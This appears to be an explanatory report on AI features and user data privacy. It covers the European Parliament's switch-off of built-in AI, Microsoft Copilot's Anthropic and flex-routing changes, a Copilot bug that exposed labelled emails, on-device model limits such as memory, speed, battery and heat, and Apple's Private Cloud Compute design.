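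### When control makes people less careful

Giving people control over their data can lead them to reveal more of it, an effect researchers call the control paradox. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment by Brandimarte and colleagues, who let some participants decide which of their survey answers would be published. Those participants disclosed more sensitive information.

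In the Duke survey, about a third of participants (116) said that privacy controls, especially deletion, would let them be more open with a chatbot. A similar number (121) doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 40 people said both.

People can safely tell a phone more if its local-only mode works as they expect, and they may get better help as a result. But a control that covers less than it seems to can leave people worse off than having no control at all. For example, Samsung's on-device-only switch does not cover the Gemini app, so someone who feels safer after turning it on could tell Gemini things she would otherwise have kept to herself.

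### Choosing the cloud on purpose

Some people would knowingly choose the server because they want the better model. In the Duke survey, 22 participants assumed that local processing would make the AI less capable. One liked keeping the chatbot out of the cloud but worried that "maybe it wouldn't be so smart?" This assumption was well founded, and it helps explain why local-only processing scored almost as low on expected helpfulness as on willingness.

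The computing students made similar trade-offs. Most wanted to keep the chatbot's memory on because it saved effort or improved the answers, and several left names in their documents because the task seemed to need them. A student who keeps a name in an email so that the summary makes sense has weighed the privacy risk and made a decision, whereas in the first session the same students pasted everything in without considering it.

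No one yet knows how many people would choose the cloud. The Duke participants only imagined using a weaker chatbot, and for a short email they might not notice any difference. A better test would give people both versions of a "Summarise" button, tell them plainly which one sends the text to the cloud, and record which they press when the email is from a clinic.

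## What happened inside organisations

At the clinic, an employee presses "Summarise", and the text is about a patient who had no part in the decision. Employers owe duties of confidence to their clients and to their own staff, whose sick notes and appraisals pass through the same office software. The law turns some of these duties into rules about contracts and records. An employee who misunderstands a feature can expose the affairs of thousands of other people by using it on a spreadsheet, whereas a private user mostly exposes her own.

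Employers have an advantage over consumers because they can have specialists review a program before anyone uses it. But the review covers the program as it was at the time, and the maker can extend it later through an update. Microsoft (2025), for example, announced new features for Copilot Chat in its office programs, and on 20 January 2026 it began extending the Outlook version to the user's entire inbox, calendar and meetings. An organisation that had approved Copilot Chat before then had approved a tool with a narrower reach, and the update did not require it to review the tool again.

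### The European Parliament switches off built-in AI

On Monday 16 February 2026, the European Parliament told its members that it had disabled "built-in artificial intelligence features" on their work devices. Politico saw the email and broke the story. Most other accounts draw on Politico's, so they do not independently confirm it. According to Cyber Daily's *EU Parliament prohibits AI features on lawmaker devices to mitigate cyber risk* (2026), an EU official listed the features as writing assistants, summarising tools, webpage summarisers and enhanced virtual assistants. Ordinary email, calendars and documents kept working.

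The European Parliament's IT department said that some of the features "use cloud services to carry out tasks that could be handled locally". It could not guarantee the security of data on AI companies' servers and was still working out how much data those companies received. It thought it safer to keep the features off until it knew. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* describes the ban as temporary and says the assessment would cover whether the processing could happen entirely on the device.

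The department complained that data left the devices needlessly, which is a stronger objection than a lack of disclosure. The complaint is plausible, since Magid had found that Siri sent Apple a message the Mac could deliver without Apple's help. But outsiders cannot check it in this case, because the Parliament refused to tell Politico which features it had disabled or which operating systems the devices used, citing the "sensitive nature" of its security measures. Reports also differ on which devices were involved. Cyber Daily mentions tablets, The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) adds smartphones, and Computing includes laptops.

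This secrecy is defensible, because a list of features and systems would help anyone planning to attack members' devices. But it also kept other organisations with the same devices from learning anything they could use.

Nobody reported a leak, and the OECD incident database entry *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026) describes the decision as precautionary and records no actual harm. The case is better evidence that customers lack information than that they were harmed. The Parliament has a professional IT department and far more bargaining power than any individual customer, but it still could not find out what its own devices were sending.

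The Parliament had less power over members' own phones. TechRadar's *EU Parliament bans AI use on government work devices* reports that the support desk asked people to "consider applying similar precautions" on them. The Next Web adds that this meant reviewing AI settings and keeping work emails and documents away from tools that scan content.

Switching off the built-in features did not reduce the demand for AI. By July, about 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of the Parliament's staff, were using AI every day, according to *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some members and assistants were drafting amendments with public chatbots. The Parliament responded by building its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, with models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral.

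"Its own" needs some qualification. Monitor's *Evropski poslanci bodo začeli uporabljati umetno inteligenco* (2026), a Slovenian report on the test version, distinguishes between open models, which an organisation can download and run itself, and ChatGPT and Claude, which the platform reached through external calls. If the finished version works the same way, a draft law typed into the hub could stay inside the Parliament or go to an American company, depending on the model the user picks. In November, Stanciuc's *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (2026) described the hub as running on the Parliament's own systems for sensitive work, with commercial tools still available for less sensitive tasks. That division would solve the problem, provided that users can tell whether they are using the Parliament's systems or a commercial tool.

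In November, the Parliament was also preparing new guidelines, including a rule never to put sensitive files into a public tool. It may have to change its rules of procedure before the guidelines can bind its members. It had apparently not announced the outcome of the assessment that led to the switch-off.

### Apple's answer to administrators

The Parliament turned off whole features because it could not separate their local work from their cloud work. Organisations that use Apple devices have the same difficulty, because Apple offers no on-device-only setting. According to Apple's June 2026 answer in *Apple Intelligence Management*, administrators can instead manage or switch off:

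- individual features that may use Private Cloud Compute (PCC)
- connections to outside AI services, such as ChatGPT
- particular apps, through Apple's existing tools for managing apps.

Apple promised that later test versions would include more controls for Siri AI and for Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera or screen shows.

Turning off a feature also disables whatever it did on the device. If boberito was right that almost all the AI features mix local and cloud processing, an employer who wanted to be certain that data stayed on the device would have to turn off nearly all of them. The person who put the question to Apple pointed out that app developers can keep their AI requests on the device. An employer could therefore guarantee local processing in an app it had written itself, but not in Apple's Mail.

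The distinction matters to an employer whose contract with a client forbids sending files to any outside server, however secure. For many other employers, PCC may be private enough to make the distinction unimportant, as Apple might argue.

### Files pasted into chatbots

Sometimes an employee knowingly sends confidential data to the cloud, using a tool the employer never approved. This has happened since chatbots became popular. In 2023, Samsung restricted their use after employees pasted internal source code into ChatGPT.

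In a more recent case, the Reconstruction Authority of New South Wales, an Australian state agency, announced late in 2025 that a former contractor had put a spreadsheet of flood victims' data into ChatGPT. The victims had applied to the agency's programme for making homes more resistant to floods. Cyber Daily reports that the file had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, with names, addresses, phone numbers and health data. Early analysis suggested that the upload could affect as many as 3,000 people. The state government found no evidence that anyone had made the data public.

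The interface was not to blame in this case, because the contractor must have known that the file was going to a chatbot, even if they had given little thought to who ran it. The applicants had provided their details to get help with their houses and did not know about the upload. The government said the department had not authorised the tool, so the rule was clear enough. Since there was no agency account, the agency presumably had no contract with OpenAI covering the data.

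Technical barriers might have worked where the rule failed. *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants*, an article for administrators, describes stopping uploads to ChatGPT as simple because "uploads are easily blocked". Limiting how many applicants' records a contractor could export would also have reduced the damage, even if the contractor had used a personal computer.

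How often this happens is hard to establish. Many of the figures come from companies that sell tools for preventing it, which is a good reason to discount them. The Parliament's figure of 2,100 daily users counts people using AI, and some of them were surely using approved tools for harmless work.

### A new company behind Copilot

With Microsoft's Copilot, employees could use only approved software and still have their documents reach a company their employer had never considered. Copilot originally relied on OpenAI's models. When Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude in September 2025, administrators had to opt in and accept Anthropic's own terms. *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* objected that organisations that opted in would lose the audit records Microsoft normally keeps of Copilot's use.

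Microsoft then made Anthropic a subprocessor, which brought Claude under Microsoft's contract. This helped customers, who now had one set of terms to read and one company to hold responsible. Microsoft requires its subprocessors to pass a security and privacy assessment and to use customer data only to provide the service it hired them for.

But the same change replaced opt-in with opt-out for most customers outside Europe. Microsoft's notice, reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*, gave them from 8 December 2025 to 7 January 2026 to find the new setting. Berry (2026), in *Data Risks*, pointed out that the data would still go to Anthropic's data centres, most of them on Amazon's and Google's clouds, regardless of the contract.

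Microsoft had also promised European customers that it would keep their data inside its EU Data Boundary, which covers the EU and the EFTA countries. In February 2025 it assured customers that it would do this without "sacrificing functionality, performance, or cloud scalability", according to a copy of its answers in BSD Insight's *EU Data Boundary for the Microsoft Cloud* (2025). Over the next year and a half, Microsoft introduced several Copilot options that process data outside the boundary.

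| Starting date | Change | Default in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2026 | Anthropic becomes a subprocessor for Copilot | Off |
| 17 April 2026 | Copilot requests may run outside the EU at busy times | On for most customers |
| 4 May 2026 | A separate setting offers Claude in Excel and PowerPoint | On, according to Microsoft's notice |

Under the April change, called flex routing, a model in the United States, Canada or Australia may handle a European employee's request when demand is high. No new company is involved. Microsoft says that the data stays encrypted in transit and that stored data remains in the EU, apart from limited records with the direct identifiers replaced. An administrator can turn flex routing off. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*, by the licensing consultancy schneider.im, says it might already be off for large businesses, schools and public bodies.

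Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026) objected that organisations bound by European rules depend on the boundary. Microsoft could fairly answer that it had disclosed the change and provided a switch. Still, flex routing is meant to keep Copilot running well at peak times, and a year earlier Microsoft had told customers that the boundary would not reduce performance.

The May setting is harder to follow. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces a notice telling European and British customers that, even if they had left the main Anthropic switch off, Claude would be available in Excel and PowerPoint unless they changed the setting. In a notice of 30 April, Microsoft told the same customers that Claude in Word would be off until an administrator enabled it. Microsoft now states that without Anthropic enabled as a subprocessor,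 "access to Anthropic models and related features is no longer available".

Taken literally, that last statement means the main switch overrides the newer one. The Spanish IT firm Everywan reads it this way in *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot*, but declines to conclude that European documents are already leaving, and that caution seems right. The default is also less certain than the May notice suggests, because Microsoft's current page confirms it only for newer accounts and refers older customers to their administrators' notices. An administrator in Munich could read all of these documents and still be unsure whether a colleague's spreadsheet goes to Claude.

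Few people inside an organisation could have known about any of this. Microsoft addressed its notices to administrators. Employees can see an indicator when Copilot uses Claude, but Microsoft's page on flex routing describes no such indicator for requests that leave the EU. A client whose contract is in the document sees neither the notices nor the indicator. The employer therefore often "consents" only because an administrator didn't open a notice and took no action, and Solove does not consider failing to opt out to be evidence of agreement.

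Turning on a feature can also change the contract that covers an organisation's data. Everywan describes a third setting, for preview versions of Claude that retain data, which Microsoft leaves off by default everywhere. If an administrator turns it on, Anthropic stops being a subprocessor and handles the data under its own terms, keeping most inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, or up to two years if its systems flag a possible breach of its rules. Microsoft also excludes Grounding with Bing Search, which lets an organisation's AI application consult the web, from its usual data protection contract, and warns in its product terms that customer data will leave the customer's geographic boundary.

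An administrator could have caught all these changes by checking, after every notice, whether the settings still matched the organisation's promises to its clients. Jersey Finance's *Anthropic Comes to Microsoft 365 Copilot* advises firms to check each Copilot product separately, because a setting in one may not apply in another.

### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised

Checking a setting is not enough if the software doesn't apply it. Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can label an email "Confidential" and set a rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. In early 2026 the rule failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, so Copilot Chat could read and summarise them.

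Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reconstructs what happened from Microsoft's advisory to administrators. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. In the version of the advisory quoted in the article, dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue", and by 10 February it was rolling out a fix across its servers. The fault lasted about three weeks after the first reports, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how long it existed before that. Microsoft had begun extending Copilot Chat to the whole Outlook inbox one day before the first reports, but nothing published connects the two events.

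TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that inboxes were unaffected, but that replies in Sent Items presumably include the earlier messages in their threads. A client's email could therefore have reached Copilot through an employee's reply.

Microsoft's defence was that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that this misses the purpose of the labels. Both points have some force. The emails were already on Microsoft's servers under contract, and Copilot showed the summaries to people who could have opened the originals, so the failure was much smaller than a leak to strangers. But the organisation had used the labels to restrict what software could do with the text, as well as which colleagues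 could read it. Microsoft itself called the processing incorrect in a notice quoted in Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (2026).

An employee who saw a summary of a labelled email had no obvious reason to suspect a fault. Administrators could miss it too. A writer at Office 365 IT Pros, who covers Microsoft 365 professionally, learned only from a reader's comment that their own organisation was affected.

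The same author describes a test that almost anyone could run. They sent a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented Project Bunny, then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Microsoft had fixed the fault by then, and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. During the fault, the same question should have produced the content. It matters that the message was in Sent Items, because a labelled email in the inbox would have passed the test even while the control was broken. The author points out that Microsoft could have run this test before release, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items.

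### Controls and their costs

A data inventory records what kinds of data an organisation holds, which tools may process each kind, and where. Without one, an administrator who reads that Claude is now available in Excel cannot tell whether the change matters. Everywan, a firm that sells this kind of help, recommends writing down each Copilot setting, who chose it and when. It estimates twenty minutes for a first review and an hour a month for reading notices, but this covers only three settings in one product. A hospital with several hundred programs would need far more time, and its inventory would start to go out of date at the next update.

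Microsoft publishes a list of its subprocessors and a dated log of exceptions to the EU Data Boundary, and customers can easily subscribe to changes in both. A careful administrator would have learned about Anthropic from these, but a list of companies cannot show flex routing, which changes the country of processing but not the company. The log does have an entry for 3 April, two weeks before flex routing began, recording that Copilot would transfer some data out of the boundary. The entry does not use the name "flex routing" or mention peak demand, so readers would have had to look further to understand it. The main difficulty for organisations is having someone who reads such entries promptly and has the authority to act on them.

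Keeping new AI features off until somebody has reviewed them is the best protection against updates, because a missed notice then does no harm. However, employees lose useful features. Microsoft warns that some Copilot features disappear if an organisation turns Anthropic off, and Everywan argues that nobody measures what staff lose this way. Everywan deploys Microsoft 365 for its customers, so it has an interest in the features staying on, but its argument is sound. A less drastic option is to enable a feature for only some employees. Administrators can limit the main Anthropic setting to chosen groups, which would let a marketing team use Claude while the lawyers wait for a review.

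A default-off policy works only if the vendor offers a setting for the specific thing an organisation wants to turn off, and Apple has none for cloud processing alone. Vendors can also retire a setting. European organisations that had opted in to Claude under Anthropic's terms had to opt in again when Microsoft replaced the old setting. The reset favoured privacy, but it undid a decision that the organisations had made and perhaps documented.

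Network blocking stops devices on an employer's network from reaching chosen servers. It works for public chatbots, which have their own addresses, but not for a new subprocessor. The employee's computer contacts Microsoft either way, and the transfer to Anthropic happens between servers that the employer cannot see. A block on the office network also doesn't affect a phone using mobile data, unless the employer manages the phone.

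Blocking a tool can make matters worse if people still want to use it. An employee who cannot open ChatGPT at work can photograph the screen with her own phone, and the employer then has no record that any data left. The Parliament is trying to avoid this by giving staff an official tool, but it has to build and run that tool and keep it good enough that staff prefer it to the chatbot on their phones.

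## How much AI processing can stay on the device

The European Parliament's IT department complained that some AI features used the cloud for work the device could have done. Whether that complaint is fair depends on the feature and the device. A recent high-end phone can correct a paragraph or summarise a short letter without the cloud. No phone can run the largest models, and many older phones can't run even the small models that phone makers now rely on.

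### Fitting a model into memory

To run a model, a device has to hold its parameters, also called weights, in memory. The space they need, in bytes, is

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

because a byte is eight bits. Developers often start with 16 bits per parameter and compress to about 4 for phones. At 4 bits:

- 3 billion parameters, the size of Apple's smaller on-device model, need 1.5 GB.
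- 20 billion parameters need 10 GB.
- 1.2 trillion parameters, a size that only servers can handle, need 600 GB.

An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of memory, which an AI model shares with the operating system and every open app. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, puts the model size limit for flagship phones at roughly 4 billion parameters in 4-bit form, or 2 GB.

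The formula gives a minimum size. *Paging the Experts* (Shams, 2026) used a public "4-bit" model with about 35 billion parameters, which should take up 17.5 GB. The model took up 20.4 GB because some of its values use more than 4 bits and it came with a component for reading images.

The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text. It stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text before writing each new token. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes an on-device model in which the last 37.5% of the layers reuse the results of earlier layers, which shrinks the cache by the same share. The phone can also skip those layers while processing the prompt, so the first word of the answer arrives about 37.5% sooner.

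Long documents are still hard to summarise on the device. InfoQ's *Google Brings Gemini Nano to ML Kit with New On-Device GenAI APIs* (2025) gives a limit of 3,000 English words for the local summariser Google offers to Android apps. A 600-word letter from a clinic fits, but a long contract doesn't. An app could summarise the contract in pieces and combine the results, though it might miss a clause on page 40 that cancels one on page 3.

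### How fast a phone can write

A language model writes one token at a time. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, has to read all its weights from memory each time. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EnerInfer*, describe this stage as limited mainly by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory. That gives an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

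If a current flagship such as the iPhone 17 Pro can read 75 GB a second, a round figure for this class of phone, the 1.5 GB model could generate at most 75 ÷ 1.5 = 50 tokens a second, and a dense 10 GB model 7.5. If the phone could hold the 600 GB model, each token would take eight seconds. At these speeds, a summary of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, would take two seconds with the smallest model and more than 13 minutes with the largest.

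Fifty tokens a second is about ten times as fast as people read, which was 4.8 tokens a second on average in a study cited by Zou and colleagues. Real speeds fall short of the limit and vary between models of the same size. When Zou and colleagues timed models with about a billion parameters on a laptop, they took 34 to 62 milliseconds per token, or roughly 29 to 16 tokens a second.

Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) reports one reviewer's tests of preview versions of Google's newest local models on a Pixel 10 Pro XL. The existing Nano 3 averaged 9.6 tokens a second, and Nano 4 Fast averaged 19.1. The more accurate Nano 4 Full averaged 5.3, with some answers as slow as 2. Google had advertised a model up to four times as fast as before, but Nano 4 Fast was only about twice as fast in these tests. It also wrote longer answers, so it often finished no sooner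 than Nano 3.

### Making models smaller

The simplest way to fit a better model on a phone is to use fewer bits per parameter, which is called quantisation. Guégain and Coignion (2026), in *The Battery Price of edge AI*, measured how this affects test scores and energy use. They compressed six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, each to 6, 4 and 2 bits, and averaged their scores on tests of common sense, mathematics, coding and truthfulness. The 6-bit versions scored only about 10% higher on average than the 4-bit versions, which scored twice as high as the 2-bit versions. On both phones in the study, an iPhone 14 and a Pixel 8, 4 bits was also the best choice for energy use.

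For this kind of compression, 4 bits looks close to the practical minimum. Apple compresses its models during training, which lets them adjust to the lost precision, so it may be able to use fewer bits without losing as much performance.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Zou and colleagues say this makes models such as the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 comparable in accuracy to larger ones. That seems overstated, because in Guégain and Coignion's tests the larger model in each family beat the smaller at every level of compression, by 88.5% on average, while using 132% more energy per token.

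Better training can still improve a model without making it bigger. Apple's human graders preferred the 2026 version of its 3-billion-parameter model on 45.6% of text prompts and the 2025 version on 23.3% (Apple counted the rest as neither).

Sparse models contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and use only some of them at a time. Apple's on-device model has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. The whole model stays in flash storage, where phones keep photos and apps, and the phone loads the experts it needs into memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 10 GB in storage, but its active weights would need only 0.5 to 2 GB of memory. Flash is too slow for the phone to fetch new experts for every token, so Apple's model selects a set of experts for each prompt and changes it only occasionally while generating the response.

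Shams tested the design that Apple avoided. On an iPhone 17 Pro Max, the 35-billion-parameter model chose new experts for every token, and if none of them was already in memory, the phone had to load 540 MiB for that token. The phone produced about 2 to 3 tokens a second, slower than most people read. Memory use peaked at 2.7 GiB, so a phone can run a model much larger than its memory if the user will wait. Shams did not test whether the answers were better than those of a smaller model that fits in memory.

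### Battery and heat

One summary uses very little power. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which a phone running at full speed answered about 500 prompts before it shut down, or about 0.2% of the battery per prompt. Continuous use takes more power. During a run of more than four minutes, Shams measured battery drain for the whole phone at a rate of 26.5% an hour.

In a test by Zou and colleagues, most of whom work at the phone maker Huawei, polishing a text on the phone took about 1.38 times as much power as sending it to the cloud. Much of that power went to generating text faster than necessary. When the researchers slowed the AI processor and the memory, those parts used 44% less power and the phone still generated more than 10 tokens a second.

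Heat limits long sessions. The processor can reach 80°C, according to *MNN-AECS* (2025), while Zou and colleagues say the back of the phone should stay below 42°C for comfort. Phones have no fan, so they slow down to cool off. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) points out that this can increase the total energy used, because the task takes longer. Shams planned 14 requests in a row but had to stop after the twelfth because the phone had warmed up.

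Google suggests a low battery as one reason to send a request to a server. An app could instead switch to a smaller local model, as Guégain and Coignion propose for low batteries and *Sustainability Is Not Linear* proposes for hot phones. The answer would be worse, but the request would stay on the phone.

Google also limits how apps can use its local model. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* states that each app has a battery quota and can use the model only while the app is open on the screen. An independent mail app therefore can't use the model to summarise messages that arrive when the app is not on the screen. It would have to wait until the user opened it, supply its own model or use a server.

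A server can save energy by reading a model's weights once to process many people's requests together. When Guégain and Coignion ran the same small models on phones and on a server that did this, the server used 48% less energy per token than the iPhone and 65% less than the Pixel. Without this sharing, the server used more than either phone. Cloud services usually run much larger models, so a phone with a small model may still use less energy than the service it replaces.

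### What runs where in late 2026

Makers explain which AI processing runs on the device and which runs on a server across scattered pages, and none of their lists is complete. Google's developer overview and Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* are the most specific about local models. For Samsung, *Use Galaxy AI without sending data to Samsung* (Matei, 2025) lists the features that still worked on a Galaxy S24+ with the on-device-only switch turned on.

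| Maker | Can run on the device | Uses a server | Hardware for local AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Dictation, expressive Siri voices, the search index | Image Playground, advanced photo editing, complex reasoning | iPhone 15 Pro or later; for the voices, an iPhone Air or 17 Pro, or an iPad or Mac with 12 GB of memory |
| Google | Summaries, proofreading, rewriting, image descriptions | Recorder summaries in extra languages, some Magic Cue suggestions | A phone or laptop on Google's list |
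| Samsung | Call translation, transcription, suggested replies, file summaries | Web page summaries, most generative photo editing | Varies by phone |
| Microsoft | Text summaries and rewriting, image creation, object removal | Copilot on the web | A Copilot+ PC |

Hardware alone doesn't easily explain which features Samsung runs on the device and which it sends to the cloud. In Matei's test, "Style and grammar" in the writing tools worked locally, but "Spelling and grammar" in the notes app needed the cloud. In July 2026, Samsung still gave summaries as an example of a cloud feature, but TechCabal's *One UI 8.5 missing features explained* (2026) reports that Samsung's newer software summarises PDFs, text files and voice recordings only on the device. The Galaxy S25 is on Google's list of phones that can summarise locally, yet 9to5Google's *How to turn on Galaxy AI’s on-device processing*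 reported that the phone's built-in summaries stopped working in on-device mode. That guide gives Samsung's explanation that some features use the cloud for faster results, which doesn't mean that the phone can't do the work.

In Microsoft's Notepad, anyone with a Copilot+ PC can summarise or rewrite text with the local model, and subscribers can switch to a cloud model. This is close to a test of how many people knowingly prefer the cloud, but only Microsoft has the results.

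The hardware requirements for on-device AI exclude many people. A Copilot+ PC needs an AI processor capable of 40 trillion operations a second, and Windows Latest's *Copilot+ PCs explained* (2024) lists minimums of 16 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage. Google requires at least 12 GB of memory and a flagship chip for Gemini Intelligence, its most advanced set of phone features. Android Authority's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (2026) reported that only seven phones supported Gemini Nano 4 in August 2026. Three were Samsung foldables that still lacked Rambler, a voice-typing feature of the Pixel 11, so support for Gemini Nano 4 doesn't guarantee access to the feature.

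Some people whose devices can't run a feature locally would prefer cloud processing to going without it. Apple's expressive voices require 12 GB of memory, so they don't work on 8 GB iPhones. In *Proposing Expressive Siri Offload via Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for 8GB Devices*, a user on Apple's developer forum asked Apple to generate the voices on its servers for people who rely on speech for accessibility. The user also argued that an 8 GB phone could run the voices locally because it already held 6.21 GB of Apple Intelligence files. Those files are in storage, so they don't show that the phone has enough working memory. But the voices use only a billion active parameters, which take up about 0.5 GB at 4 bits each, so the weights alone don't explain the 12 GB requirement.

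### Better models and bigger jobs

Local AI is improving quickly. Chou and Chang (2026) say in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that Google's new model uses up to 60% less battery, and Google advertises in *The Pixel 11 series* that local AI tasks run up to 3.5 times as fast as before. These are the maker's best-case figures, and the Pixel 10 test suggests that the real gains will be smaller.

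Server models are improving too, perhaps faster than on-device models. Apple's graders preferred its new main server model on 64.7% of text prompts and the old one on 8.7%, a much wider margin than for the phone model. Users who compare the server and phone models may therefore find the phone model more disappointing each year, even though it is improving.

Agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, also require more processing. An agent might search the user's mail, read a lease, check a calendar and draft a reply. If that took 5,000 tokens of output, the Pixel 10 running Nano 4 Fast would need more than four minutes. Apple sends "agentic tool-use and complex reasoning" to Nvidia chips in Google Cloud, according to Apple's security blog, as quoted in Willison (2026). The index used to find the lease stays on the phone, but the model that processes the lease may run in the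 cloud.

Some features have gained cloud processing after launch. 9to5Google (2026) reported in June that Pixel Screenshots, an app for searching saved images of the screen, would use Private AI Compute, Google's confidential inference system. One reader, who had kept those images out of Google's photo service, was "quite unhappy". The Recorder app also gained cloud processing, to summarise more languages. Neowin's *Google introduces Private AI Compute to securely process on-device data* notes that Recorder's local model had been limited in languages and accuracy, so the change benefited its users.

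Memory is also getting more expensive. Engadget's *Google's Pixel 11 phones offer more proactive AI notifications and help* describes its cost as "skyrocketing over the last year". If that continues, phone makers will find it harder to put 12 GB into cheaper models, and people whose phones have less will have to use a server for many AI features or go without them.

### Other reasons to use a server

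Cost should encourage companies to run AI on the device. Google tells developers that its local model adds no server cost per request, since the customer supplies the processor and the power. Microsoft's approach in Notepad is consistent with this, as it offers local AI to everyone with the right PC but cloud AI only to subscribers. However, a local feature costs more to build if it has to work on dozens of phones with different chips and versions of Gemini Nano. A small developer who wants the same "Summarise" button on every phone needs a server for the older ones anyway, and may find it simplest to use that server for all of them.

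Models are easier to update on a server, where a company can replace a faulty one for everyone at once. Local models require large downloads, and users reacted badly when Chrome downloaded a 4 GB file without announcing it. Microsoft updates its local models through Windows Update, separately from the main Windows features, so it can fix a model without releasing a new version of Windows.

A company may send data off the device to prevent abuse, even if the model runs locally. Microsoft gives this reason for collecting prompts from Cocreator, which generates images on the PC. A company could instead put a filter on the device, but users could tamper with it, and the company would not learn about attempts to bypass it.

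Whether companies choose servers to collect data is much harder to establish, because they have little reason to say so. Google has used ordinary consumers' Gemini requests to train its products, and Samsung's documentation in early 2025 allowed its cloud models to do the same. Neither company would have received that text if all processing had been local, so both could benefit from using servers, but this doesn't show that the benefit decided the design. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute are evidence against that motive, since both companies have spent heavily to build servers that are supposed to keep them from reading the requests.

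### What a phone could do without help

A recent flagship phone can handle short text tasks without a server, such as correcting grammar, changing the tone of a message, suggesting replies, translating between supported languages and summarising an email of ordinary length. Existing products do each of these locally. A Copilot+ PC can also remove an object from a photo locally, as can a Galaxy S26 Ultra, according to SamMobile (2026). On a phone, a server is still close to necessary for long contracts, difficult reasoning and tasks that involve several apps.

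The loss of quality is harder to quantify, because Apple's published results compare each model with its predecessor, not the phone's model with the server's. For grammar and tone, the loss is probably small, and the user can check the result at a glance. Summaries are riskier because people use them to avoid reading the original. In the Pixel 10 test, all three local models accurately condensed a short passage about a customer survey, but each left out the satisfaction figures, and Nano 3 got a simple equation wrong. A summary of the clinic's letter could similarly omit a dosage. But the letter takes only a few minutes to read, so a patient who wants to keep it on her phone can check the local summary against the original.

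## Cloud systems designed so that the operator cannot read the data

The same patient could not easily check a summary of her whole hospital file, and the file might be too long for the model on her phone. To get a summary, she would have to send the file to a larger model on a server. With confidential inference, companies try to let her use that model without getting a copy of the file themselves.

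Ordinary encryption alone cannot keep the operator from reading the data, because the model needs readable text. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but so far only for simple tasks. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of Google's system by the security company NCC Group, estimates that an AI request takes millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks. The server therefore has to decrypt the file. These systems protect the data by limiting which servers can decrypt it and what they can do with the text afterwards.

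### One request, step by step

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's original account of the system, gives the stages of a PCC request:

1. The phone puts together the prompt, the text the model needs and the choice of model.
2. It adds a single-use credential, which proves that the request is valid without identifying the user.
3. A load balancer, the machine that shares out work, offers the phone a small set of servers that are probably free. It has no information about who is asking.
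4. The phone checks the certificate and attestation of each server and rejects any that fail.
5. It encrypts the request so that only the remaining servers can decrypt it.
6. The request passes through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address from Apple.
7. One server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
8. The server deletes the user's data. Each time it restarts, it also replaces the keys to its storage, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

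The credential in step 2 uses a blind signature. Apple signs a token without seeing it, and can later recognise the signature but cannot tell who requested the token.

Attestation, in step 4, depends on a measurement, which is a checksum calculated from the server's software. This short code changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The server's security chip signs the measurement with a key that never leaves the chip, and ties the measurement to the public key that phones use to encrypt requests. The phone verifies the signature and looks for the same measurement in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove one without being detected. If the measurement is not in the log, the phone does not send the request.

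Attestation identifies the software but does not establish that it is harmless. A program that copied every request to Apple's advertising department would pass the check if Apple had entered it in the log. The safeguard is that someone might discover this by inspecting the software, which Apple publishes along with some of the source code. Apple also pays people who find serious flaws. But it gives itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish, or until the related software updates come out if that is sooner, so a phone may trust software that no outsider has yet examined. The log would preserve the evidence, which should deter Apple from cheating but would not protect anyone whose request had already been sent.

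### What Apple's five requirements prevent

Apple designed PCC to meet five requirements, each aimed at something that can go wrong in an ordinary data centre.

| Requirement | What it means | A failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses the data only for the request and keeps none of it | A software update starts logging users' text |
| Enforceable guarantees | The protection is technical and doesn't depend on machines outside the system | A load balancer that can decrypt traffic records thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault |
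| No privileged runtime access | Administrators have no way round the protection, even in an emergency | An engineer backing up a failing server copies users' data, or a criminal steals the engineer's login |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't go after one user without attacking the whole system | Someone who controls one server steers a chosen person's requests to it |
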